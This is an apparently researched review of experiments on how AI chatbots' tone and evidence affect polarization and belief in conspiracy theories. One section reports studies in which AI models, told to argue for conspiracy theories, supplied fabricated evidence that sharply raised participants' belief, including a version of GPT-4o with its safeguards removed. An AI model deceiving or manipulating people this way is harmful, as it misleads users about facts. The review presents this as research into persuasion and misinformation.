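Anne Rasmussen, one of the researchers, says in the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) that they saw "no signs that people change their minds". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because everyone received a counterargument, so the researchers could compare different kinds of counterargument but could not compare them with receiving none. If all the counterarguments had softened people's views by the same amount, as the two main arguing chatbots did in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the experiment would not have detected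 it.

The two studies measured different feelings, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found no detectable effect of tone on affective polarization, which they measured as the gap between people's feelings towards the two main parties. Hruschka and Appel asked about feelings towards a person who disagrees on the issue that the participant had just discussed. A courteous argument about gun laws could plausibly improve feelings towards such a person without affecting feelings towards a party, since people have many other reasons to dislike a party. One reply of a few sentences is also a much weaker experience than a conversation.

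Tone did change how participants judged the argument. They rated the disrespectful writer's arguments as weaker, and the writer as less well informed and more extreme, even though the evidence in the reply was the same. The respectful writer's arguments seemed stronger but did not persuade more people. People can apparently concede that an opponent argues well and still keep their position.

Evidence and openness to compromise improved the answers by similar amounts whether the tone was respectful or not. The effects varied little by age, education or party, but openness to compromise and leaving out the party helped more among people who seldom or never use social media. The researchers suggest that regular users may have grown used to the style of argument there.

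### Politer conversations between people

An earlier experiment distinguished better conversations from changed opinions, but its AI helped two people talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly offered one partner three new versions of a message before it was sent. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person could legitimately hold a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original.

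Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The new messages covered the same topics as the originals but contained more acknowledgement, hedging and positive emotion. The main change was therefore in tone, although acknowledging that an opposing view is legitimate is also a small concession.

The people who received the reworded messages benefited most. When their partner had seen at least one suggestion, they rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to grant political opponents the same respect and right to speak that one expects for oneself. This second difference was about 6 points when the partner had seen all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted that long. People who stay in a conversation may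 differ from those who leave, although the researchers' checks suggest that this did not distort the comparison.

The writers who used the assistant also gained in reciprocity by similar amounts. They didn't rate their conversations more highly, which makes sense because their partners had no help in sounding respectful. Both practising and receiving a respectful tone may therefore affect people's attitudes to opponents, but an experiment with a courteous chatbot can't easily test the effect of practising one.

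Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the conversations, and the assistant did not affect the shift. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and welcomed it, because they wanted to improve conversations without steering people towards a position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effects, even on attitudes to opponents. That experiment did not test a chatbot that argues, but its result is a reason to doubt that the warmer feelings Hruschka and Appel found after one conversation would last for months.

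Listening may have the same limits when people do the listening. In a field experiment, *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested the common belief that listening to people makes them easier to persuade. According to Hebrew University's summary, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, listening can improve the connection between two people without making persuasion more effective. The summary suggests that content, especially personal stories, may matter more than delivery for deeply held political attitudes. If so, the similar results of the blunt and listening chatbots may have more to do with how persuasion works in general than with AI.

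### Do people copy the tone they meet?

In both main studies, people mirrored the style of the messages they received. Hruschka and Appel scored the users' messages with the same software they used for the chatbots' messages. People who talked to the listening chatbot wrote more receptively than those who talked to the blunt one (d = 0.61) or chatted about firefighters (d = 0.49). The chatbot that was receptive but asked no questions had a similar effect (d = 0.67 compared with the blunt chatbot). Receptive wording alone therefore changed people's manners, but it did not make them warmer towards opponents than the firefighter chat did.

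In Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment, participants mirrored both the content and the tone of the replies they received. They were more disrespectful when the reply was disrespectful, gave more reasons when it offered evidence, showed more openness to compromise when it did, and made more partisan attacks when its writer was from the opposing party. They were also less disrespectful when the reply offered evidence or compromise, even if it mocked them. A chatbot can therefore make a conversation somewhat more civil by giving good reasons.

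However, people who mirror a respectful tone may not feel as respectful as they sound. They may answer politely because rudeness would be awkward in that conversation.

The new manners did not persist in the most direct test. At the end of their second experiment, Hruschka and Appel asked participants to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic. People who had just talked to the listening chatbot wrote no more receptively than the others. Both the topic and the partner had changed, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. People also said they were more willing to talk to opponents, but this result suggests that they may not be more receptive when they do.

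Other research hints that an AI's tone may carry over into how people talk to each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before a discussion with each other, and the results suggest that an agreeable chatbot may encourage more affirming language. That chatbot both sounded pleasant and reinforced people's opinions, so the cause might be its agreement rather than its tone. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that online political comments became more civil after ChatGPT's release, even among comments classified as human-written. Positions moved further apart over the same period. The rise in civility fits the idea that people pick up politer habits from the AI text around them, but the classifier may have mistaken some polite AI comments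 for human ones.

Users can also influence the model. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) studies this in simulated five-turn debates, including whether the user's style of argument affects how receptive the model is. If each side adapts to the other, a small difference in the opening messages could grow over a long conversation. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues raise the possibility of such virtuous and vicious cycles but could not observe them because each participant wrote only one answer.

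### Why did hostility harden views in only one design?

Velez and Liu found that hostile paragraphs made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position, but sarcasm and bluntness had no such effect on opinions in the other two studies. Several differences in study design could explain this.

| | Velez and Liu, Experiments 4 and 5 | Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues | Hruschka and Appel |
|---|---|---|---|
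| Issue | one the participant cared deeply about | one that mattered to the participant | the participant's most extreme view out of four set issues |
| Hostile version | a whole paragraph of emotional attack | a sentence or two of sarcasm or ridicule | firm, direct contradiction in a live chat |
| Supposed author | not revealed until the end | a social media user | an AI |
| Comparison | unrelated text, and a civil paragraph in Experiment 5 | a respectful version | a listening chatbot and a chat about firefighters |
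| Measure of opinion | willingness to defend the position and to make sacrifices for it | agreement and certainty | position on an 11-point scale |
| Result of hostility | more willing to make sacrifices, mixed result for defense | no difference | opinions softened as much as with listening |

Motivated reasoning would suggest strength of attitude as the explanation. This could account for the contrast with Hruschka and Appel, whose participants held firm views on the four preset issues but may not have cared deeply about any of them. It doesn't explain the contrast with Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, whose participants also named their own issues, often abortion, healthcare or immigration, but did not harden their positions in response to disrespect.

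The intensity of the hostility is a more likely explanation. Unlike their civil paragraphs, Velez and Liu's hostile ones used words such as "reprehensible", "audacity" and "callous", and kept up the attack from the first sentence to the last. One accused a participant of endangering the country to serve a "misguided environmental agenda". In Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment, participants who read "Utter nonsense" often then read evidence or an offer to keep talking. The blunt chatbot was milder still, because it was instructed to avoid receptive phrases rather than to insult people. Hostility may only annoy people until it passes a certain level, beyond which they hold their views more firmly. None of the three studies tested this by increasing the hostility in steps.

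The same kind of message can also appear to moderate people on one outcome measure but not on another. In Velez and Liu's third experiment, a civil rebuttal lowered agreement by half a point, but similar rebuttals in the fifth did not lower willingness to make sacrifices. Neither of the other studies asked what people would give up for their position. Their participants might have become more willing to fight for it without changing the position itself, in which case the findings would not conflict.

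The comparison groups also make the conflict look larger than it is. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues compared a disrespectful reply with a respectful one. Velez and Liu made the matching comparison in Experiment 5, between hostile and civil paragraphs, and found only uncertain evidence that hostility itself hardens opinions.

Participants' beliefs about who wrote the message explain less. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' participants thought they were answering another social media user, and their opinions did not harden, so believing that a person wrote the insult does not seem to be enough to harden opinions. That belief could still matter when combined with greater hostility. Hruschka and Appel recommend comparing the same messages with human and AI labels, which their own experiments did not do.

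Velez and Liu offer a tit-for-tat explanation for hardening, in which people answer an aggressive message aggressively and then become entrenched. In Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment, people mirrored the aggression, but their positions and certainty stayed the same. Answering rudely once is therefore not enough to entrench someone, though a long quarrel might be.

The most plausible reasons for the different results are how hostile the messages were and which outcomes the studies measured. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare mild sarcasm with sustained abuse in a single experiment, and ask participants both what they think about the issue and what they would sacrifice for it. The results would be most useful to developers if participants knew they were talking to an AI and could reply. Of the three studies, only Hruschka and Appel's met those conditions, and their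 blunt chatbot was far less hostile than Velez and Liu's paragraphs.

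## When AI conversations reduce conspiracy belief, is it the tone or the evidence?

Conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and most of this effect seems to come from the evidence. The experiments that tested parts of the conversation separately don't rule out a smaller effect from tone, and none of them tested a hostile chatbot.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis left out anyone who rated it below 50.

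The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to abandon the theory. They exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking conversation than after an unrelated one. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Participants lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the believers who had the debunking conversation ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not risen again when the researchers followed up after ten days and after two months. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview,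 but only by about 6 points.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief did not clearly fall, although the model had the same instruction to talk them out of it. This group was tiny, but its result is what one would expect if evidence, rather than tone, reduced belief in the false theories.

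The paper has since needed a correction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The point figures above come from the original version. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist who helped introduce the idea of a backfire effect, has reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments.

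Other studies extend the finding, though many of them share researchers with the original. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are among the oldest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on very recent theories, with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes this research as evidence that a chatbot can counter such theories before they become entrenched.

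### Rival explanations

The 2024 experiments didn't show why the conversations reduced conspiracy belief. The AI gave people evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing, but it also built rapport with them, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, published in November 2026, Costello and colleagues tested several explanations against one another.

The simplest explanation is that believers had never heard a good answer to their particular evidence. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave may have heard plenty of scorn without learning that a horizontal rod held the flag out. Few human debunkers know enough to answer whatever a believer brings up, but a language model usually can.

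Alternatively, people may defer to a machine because they think it has no stake in the matter. Annie Duke, a cognitive psychologist, similarly suggested in a column quoted in Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed* that arguing with a machine may not trigger a person's sense of identity the way arguing with a human does.

A third explanation is tone. An AI is patient and doesn't sneer, so people may feel less need to defend themselves. Long, respectful conversation is also central to deep canvassing, in which campaigners talk with voters about their experiences, and to motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

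The effect could also come partly from the way researchers measured belief. Participants wrote out their evidence just before the first rating, and explaining a belief can change how sure a person feels. The sentence they rated often included that evidence. If it said the moon landing was faked because the flag waved, a participant could lower the rating after learning that a rod held the flag out and still think the landing was fake.

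### Removing one ingredient at a time

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. One group of 333 had the original conversation, and seven smaller groups each had a version with one ingredient removed or changed. If an ingredient is necessary, belief should fall much less without it. The table gives the average fall in belief in each group and the difference from the original group after adjusting for starting belief. A positive difference means belief fell further than in the original group.

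| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief | Difference from original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 10.9 | |
| Inform only | told the AI to describe the evidence, not to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | roughly halved the length | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Debate | told participants that they would debate the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
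| Open persuasion | told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| General statement | left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Early rating | asked for the rating before participants gave their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts | told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

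Only the no-facts version clearly did worse than the original. Among people who started above the midpoint, 6% of those who talked to the no-facts version ended below it, compared with 17% of those who talked to the original.

The results in the last two columns also resolve most of the measurement objection. Belief fell just as far when the sentence participants rated left out their evidence, so they were conceding more than a detail. Asking for the rating early made little difference either.

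The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is needed. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). A back-and-forth exchange may add something, perhaps because the AI can answer objections or because people warm to it, but most of the effect doesn't require a conversation.

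The unrelated chat also helps to interpret the no-facts result. The first experiment had no such group, but if its participants would have drifted down by the same 1.4 points anyway, the effects of the two versions were roughly:

original: 10.9 − 1.4 = 9.5 points

no facts: 3.8 − 1.4 = 2.4 points

By this estimate, an AI that calls the theory false but gives no evidence has about a quarter of the usual effect. The fraction is approximate because the comparison uses results from two different samples and two different models.

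### Rapport, stories and empathy

To find out what the AI had done in each version, Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first message on 16 persuasion strategies. Many of these tended to occur together, and a statistical analysis grouped them into five components:

- facts and evidence, including alternative explanations and flaws in the theory's logic
- sources and expert opinion
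- rapport, which covers validation, patience, shared values and attention to the feelings behind a belief
- stories and metaphors
- empathy for others, such as asking the believer to think about people whom the events or the theory have hurt

Rapport is the closest of the five to tone, although it includes finding shared values, which also adds content. The no-facts version scored almost the same on rapport as the original. The inform-only version matched the original on facts and evidence but scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport. The four-chatbot design that would separate tone from evidence is therefore missing only a version with low rapport and no facts.

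| | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| With rapport | original: 10.9 | no facts: 3.8 |
| With much less rapport | inform only: 11.6 | not tested |

Removing the evidence eliminated most of the effect, while removing most of the rapport made no detectable difference. The interval for the inform-only version includes an effect up to 3.7 points smaller than the original, about a third of the original fall in belief, but it also includes a larger effect. A slightly larger share of the inform-only version's claims were specific and checkable (53%, compared with 48% in the original), which may have offset a small reduction in the effect from its drier tone.

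The researchers then compared people who had talked to the same version, to see whether any of the five components was linked to how much each person's belief changed. Each extra standard deviation of facts and evidence was associated with a further fall of 4.9 points, and each extra standard deviation of sources and experts with a further fall of 3.2 points. The figures for rapport (−0.1, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.9), stories (−1.1) and empathy for others (−0.8) were close to zero, although a second analysis that allowed for curved relationships found a small negative link for empathy.

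These links are correlations. The model wrote each message in response to what the participant had said, and it may have offered more comfort to the people who sounded hardest to persuade. If so, rapport would look less effective than it is.

When it couldn't use facts, the model acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11, in 91% of its first messages. It also relied on analogies. It told one believer in a plot behind the Kennedy assassination that stories grow in the retelling, as in a game of telephone, and that person's belief fell from 76 to 40. It told a believer in a scheme to reduce the world's population that shadows can look like monsters in the dark, and that person's belief stayed at 100.

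Some of these replies contained reasoning despite the instructions. For example, the AI invited a person who believed that an ancient group controls society to consider how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, then to imagine a global group keeping one for centuries. This person's belief fell from 75 to 50. Part of the 3.8-point fall may therefore come from reasoning, which would make the effect of warmth and stories even smaller.

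Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief had fallen credited new facts and clear logic most often. Some also mentioned that the AI was polite or patient, and a few whose belief hadn't changed complained that it was cold or read like a textbook. About a quarter of the no-facts group said that it strayed off topic or stayed too general, compared with 4% in the other groups. However, people don't always know what persuaded them, and courtesy could influence them without their noticing.

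Stronger support comes from a comparison that doesn't rely on anyone's account. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 906 people whose theory a separate fact-checking model had labelled false or mostly false, where the evidence against it should be strongest. Belief fell by 13.4 points in the original version, compared with 11.0 in the first analysis, and by 2.9 points in the no-facts version, compared with 3.8. These figures adjust for starting belief, so they differ slightly from the raw ones. If a pleasant conversation were responsible for the fall, whether the theory was false shouldn't matter much.

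Specific rebuttal also has an advantage outside AI conversations. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a review by Stasielowicz that combined many earlier studies on reducing conspiracy belief. Scrutinizing a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and offering another explanation of the events could make a message more persuasive.

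### How much room is left for tone?

The results show that a warm tone is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect. They provide much less evidence about whether a bad tone could make a good argument unpersuasive.

No version of the chatbot in *Just the Facts* was hostile. The inform-only version was plain and the concise one was brisk, but the researchers did not tell either to mock or scold anyone. In Velez and Liu's experiments, the replies that hardened some people's views were sustained personal attacks, far more hostile than anything in *Just the Facts*.

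The debate version changed only the participants' instructions. They read that they would be debating the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other, though the same page still called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental". The model received the same instructions as in the original version and wasn't told about the debate, so participants who expected an opponent got the usual courteous replies. The result shows that expecting a debate doesn't stop people from changing their minds, but it doesn't show how they respond when the AI's tone is argumentative.

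The no-facts version has the opposite problem of changing several things at once. Some of the 7-point gap could come from readers who found the added stories evasive. The near-zero figures for stories and empathy suggest that this accounts for little of the gap, but confirming it would require testing a chatbot that leaves out the evidence and puts nothing in its place.

The comparisons could also reliably detect only differences larger than about half the original effect. *Just the Facts* would probably have missed a tone effect of 2 or 3 points on the belief scale, though an effect of that size would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

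A courteous tone may also help by keeping users in the conversation long enough to read the evidence, but these experiments don't measure that. Researchers pay participants to finish a conversation, while an ordinary user can close the window after the first irritating reply. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that many entrenched believers probably won't choose to talk to a debunking chatbot at all.

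Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot tailored its arguments to the information behind a person's claim, and another to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claims more than an unrelated chat or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between the two chatbots.

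### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

If people change their minds because they trust a neutral machine, they should resist an AI that openly tries to persuade them, or one they believe is human. *Just the Facts* tested the first prediction in its open-persuasion version, and conspiracy belief still fell by 9.1 points.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 955 people talked to a language model that argued with facts and evidence. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell in every group, with no significant differences between groups. This is the most direct test of conversational style in debunking, but sounding human isn't the same as sounding warm,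 and the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

A separate research group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), went further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. Neither study supports Duke's suggestion that people open up because no human is involved.

Trust in AI still matters to some extent. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants, who had all rated their general trust in AI before the conversation. Each additional point on the 7-point trust scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below the average in trust, so the researchers describe trust as helpful but unnecessary. By the same estimate, however, it fell by about 17 points among people one standard deviation above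 the average, a substantial difference. Trust was not randomly assigned, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade.

An experiment that deliberately tried to damage trust provides firmer evidence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a warning about bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. The stronger of two warnings also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and slightly lowered their general trust in chatbots (d = −0.10).

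This is compatible with the open-persuasion result, because a 28% loss in *Just the Facts* would have been about 3 points, well inside that version's interval. An announced wish to persuade may also worry people less than a suspected political motive. An AI's neutrality could therefore add to the effect of its evidence without being the main reason the conversations work.

### Questions without facts

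One experiment suggests that an AI can reduce conspiracy belief without supplying evidence. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested techniques from street epistemology, a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to a belief and how reliable that way of reaching it is. The chatbot asked believers for their reasons and then for their reservations. Their belief fell even though the chatbot introduced no facts and did not argue.

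Belief fell among participants who talked to this chatbot, whose manner was close to active listening. It also fell among participants who wrote down their reasons or their reservations without talking to anyone, with no significant difference between the groups, so tone probably doesn't explain the effect. The most likely cause is reflection, since a person who tries to justify a belief may notice that the justification is thin. Reflection also weakened belief in ordinary statements, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, so it isn't a way to tell true beliefs from false ones.

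The participants also differed from those in the other studies. The researchers chose people who rated their belief from 6 to 9 out of 10, which left out the fully convinced. Some of the fall in belief may also be regression to the mean. On average, belief didn't change among those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, evidence reduced belief even among participants who endorsed nearly all of 15 listed conspiracy theories.

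Questions can apparently weaken a belief that a person already half doubts, while firm believers seem to need counterevidence. No experiment has yet compared the two methods among the same people.

### When AI argues for a conspiracy theory

If people respond to evidence, false evidence might persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale. The last three models come from the fourth experiment, which used leading models of the time and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

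| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was about as good at creating conspiracy belief as at reducing it. One participant's rating of the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims. In general, such corrections left people slightly more sceptical than they had been at the start.

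People are therefore persuaded by whatever looks like evidence to them. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but barely reduced its effectiveness at debunking them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. Accurate claims can still mislead, because a selection of true facts can suggest a false conclusion. Among standard GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points.

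A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

These experiments also show that perceived tone depends closely on agreement. The researchers varied which side the AI took, not how friendly it was, yet participants in the first experiment rated the pro-conspiracy AI as more collaborative than the debunking AI (0.83 compared with 0.41, on a scale from −2 to 2). They also thought its arguments were stronger, and their trust in AI rose more (by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.37). One sentence in the paper reports higher ratings for the debunking AI in the pooled data, but it contradicts the results of the individual experiments and the paper's own summary. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the pro-conspiracy AI was rated higher because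 participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so it affirmed their judgment while the debunking AI challenged it.

In that experiment, the AI that seemed friendlier did not change people's beliefs more than the other AI did. This is only weak evidence against a large role for perceived warmth, because the two chatbots also made different claims, and more than twice as many of the pro-conspiracy AI's claims were false. Users who trusted AI more were more open to both sound corrections and false conspiracy theories. For each standard deviation of trust in AI, the gap between the two chatbots' effects widened by 5.4 points.

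## Can conversations with AI reduce political polarization, in experiments and in ordinary use?

A single conversation with an AI can moderate people's political opinions or improve their feelings towards opponents. In ordinary use, the effect on opinions seems to be about a tenth as large, probably because people seldom have that kind of conversation. Most of the experiments varied something other than tone, such as the side the chatbot took or the party it claimed to support. They show how much those other factors matter, and one also varied tone.

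### Three ways to use a chatbot against polarization

The most direct approach is persuasion. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans what the next administration should do about Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter treated the midpoint (keep support at its current level) as the unpolarized answer and excluded anyone who chose it. About half of the participants then spent six minutes talking with GPT-4o, which tried to move them to the midpoint.

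The model had a separate list of arguments for each side. The list for opponents of aid included its cost as a share of GDP, about 0.35% ("We don't pay all that much"), while the list for supporters included the total, about $175 billion ("We pay a lot"). Walter had the arguments fact-checked, but each participant got only the facts meant to move them towards the middle. The middle is itself a policy position, but Walter defends choosing it as a natural reference point and notes that it was the most popular answer before the exclusions.

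The other participants discussed Ukraine with a chatbot that was instructed to make them "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them, using facts that supported their side. Walter calls this chatbot neutral, but in an earlier draft he described it more accurately as confirming participants' existing views. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that argues with participants to one that agrees with them.

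Kim and colleagues tried to defy people's expectations instead. Most people expect supporters of the other party to disagree with them, so they learn nothing from one more disagreement. They might reconsider what a party label means if an opponent agrees with them or an ally disagrees. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and explained their position. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of GPT-4.1, which spoke as a supporter of the person's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed on the issue. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a simulated Republican who also opposed them. Each conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

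Arguing for the other side in a classroom debate can soften students' opinions. Zhu and colleagues adapted this method by asking 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Of these, 58 wrote an essay alone and 469 argued with GPT-5.1, which always opposed the participant's assigned side. People arguing for their own view therefore read counterarguments to it, while people arguing against their own view read the AI's defense of it. Two weeks later, 350 of the participants completed the same kind of task on a new topic.

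### Which conversations changed opinions?

Walter's persuading chatbot moved a third of its users towards the middle.

| Change in opinion on Ukraine | Validating chatbot | Persuading chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Further from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Same distance | 84.2% | 62.6% |

Distance from the middle, which can range from 0 to 3 points, fell on average by 0.39 points more with the persuading chatbot than with the validating one (d of about 0.4). The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%. Most people didn't change their answer, so the average reflects fairly large changes in a minority.

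The validating chatbot barely changed people's opinions. If it had hardened them, the persuading chatbot would have looked more effective than it was by comparison. Some hardening could still be hidden, because people who started at 1 or 7, the ends of the scale, could not give a more extreme answer.

A more serious worry is that the persuading chatbot told people which answer was best, so some may have ticked it out of politeness or because they guessed the study's purpose. Walter's best evidence against this is a disguised follow-up a month later, which still found an effect.

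Zhu and colleagues also found that people who defended their own view against the chatbot shifted further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43) or played devil's advocate (d = 0.20). The researchers had expected the devil's advocates to shift more. They suggest that hearing a knowledgeable AI defend these participants' real opinion discouraged them from rethinking it. About 17% of the devil's advocates also failed to argue their assigned side, which probably weakened the exercise.

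In Kim and colleagues' experiment, nobody's opinion changed noticeably, even after a conversation with a chatbot that disagreed with them. The most likely reason is that this chatbot had a position to represent, whereas Walter's chatbot had a target and a page of arguments, and Zhu and colleagues' conversations had a median length of 16 minutes.

Walter's second experiment tested whether chatting moderates opinions more than reading arguments does. After giving their opinion on reducing immigration, 838 Americans chatted with GPT-4o, chatted with another participant who could earn $1 for moving them towards the middle, or read a list of arguments. The AI and the human persuaders could both use this list. Distance from the middle fell by 0.24 points among those who read the list, 0.14 among those who chatted with the AI and 0.10 among those who chatted with a person. The change after the human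 chats could be due to chance, and so could the differences between the three groups.

This experiment had no control group that received no persuasion, so it can't show how much of each fall was regression to the mean. The human persuaders moved 0.12 points towards the middle, although nobody had instructed their partners to persuade them. Much of the fall after the AI chat may therefore have been regression to the mean, or the effect of meeting the other side in any form. The result gives reason to doubt that a conversation moderates people more than a good list of arguments does.

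The finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive already looks dated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that newer systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, apparently because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

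More arguments didn't seem to help in Walter's chats, however. The AI made a median of five per conversation, compared with three in human chats, and each additional AI argument was associated with 0.10 points less movement towards the middle. Walter thinks the extra arguments added little that was new and put some people off. People's resistance may also have led the AI to make more arguments. In the first experiment, the model was instructed to stop only when the person was convinced, and Walter says the chatbot worked the same way in the second, so it would have argued longest with the people who were hardest to convince.

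### Feelings about opponents

Kim and colleagues' chatbots did change people's feelings. The table compares three of them with the fourth, which supported the participant's party and agreed with the participant on the issue. All the scales except satisfaction run from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between the parties | Perceived gap between the parties on the issue | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
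|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | no clear change | −0.71 |

Both surprising chatbots narrowed the gap in warmth. The ally that disagreed made people 2.3 points colder towards their own party, while the opponent that agreed made them 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. The agreeing opponent worked for both Democrats and Republicans and on both economic and more divisive topics, but the disagreeing ally had a clear effect only among Democrats and only on the more divisive topics.

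A five-point change is small beside the starting gap of 47.5. But it is large by the standards of this research, since Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that two points equal about three years' growth in American partisan animosity. The comparison group chatted with an agreeable ally, which may itself make people more partisan. If so, part of each effect in the table comes from avoiding that harm. The researchers chose this comparison because most political talk is between people who agree.

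Zhu and colleagues measured the gap between people's opinions of those who agree with them and those who don't. The gap shrank more among participants who defended their own view against the AI than among those who played devil's advocate (d = 0.21). The difference from essay writers was larger (d = 0.33) but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058) because there were so few essay writers. Changed opinions could explain only about 15% of the advantage over devil's advocates. Most of the improvement must have had another cause, perhaps that people found the opposing case more reasonable than they had expected.

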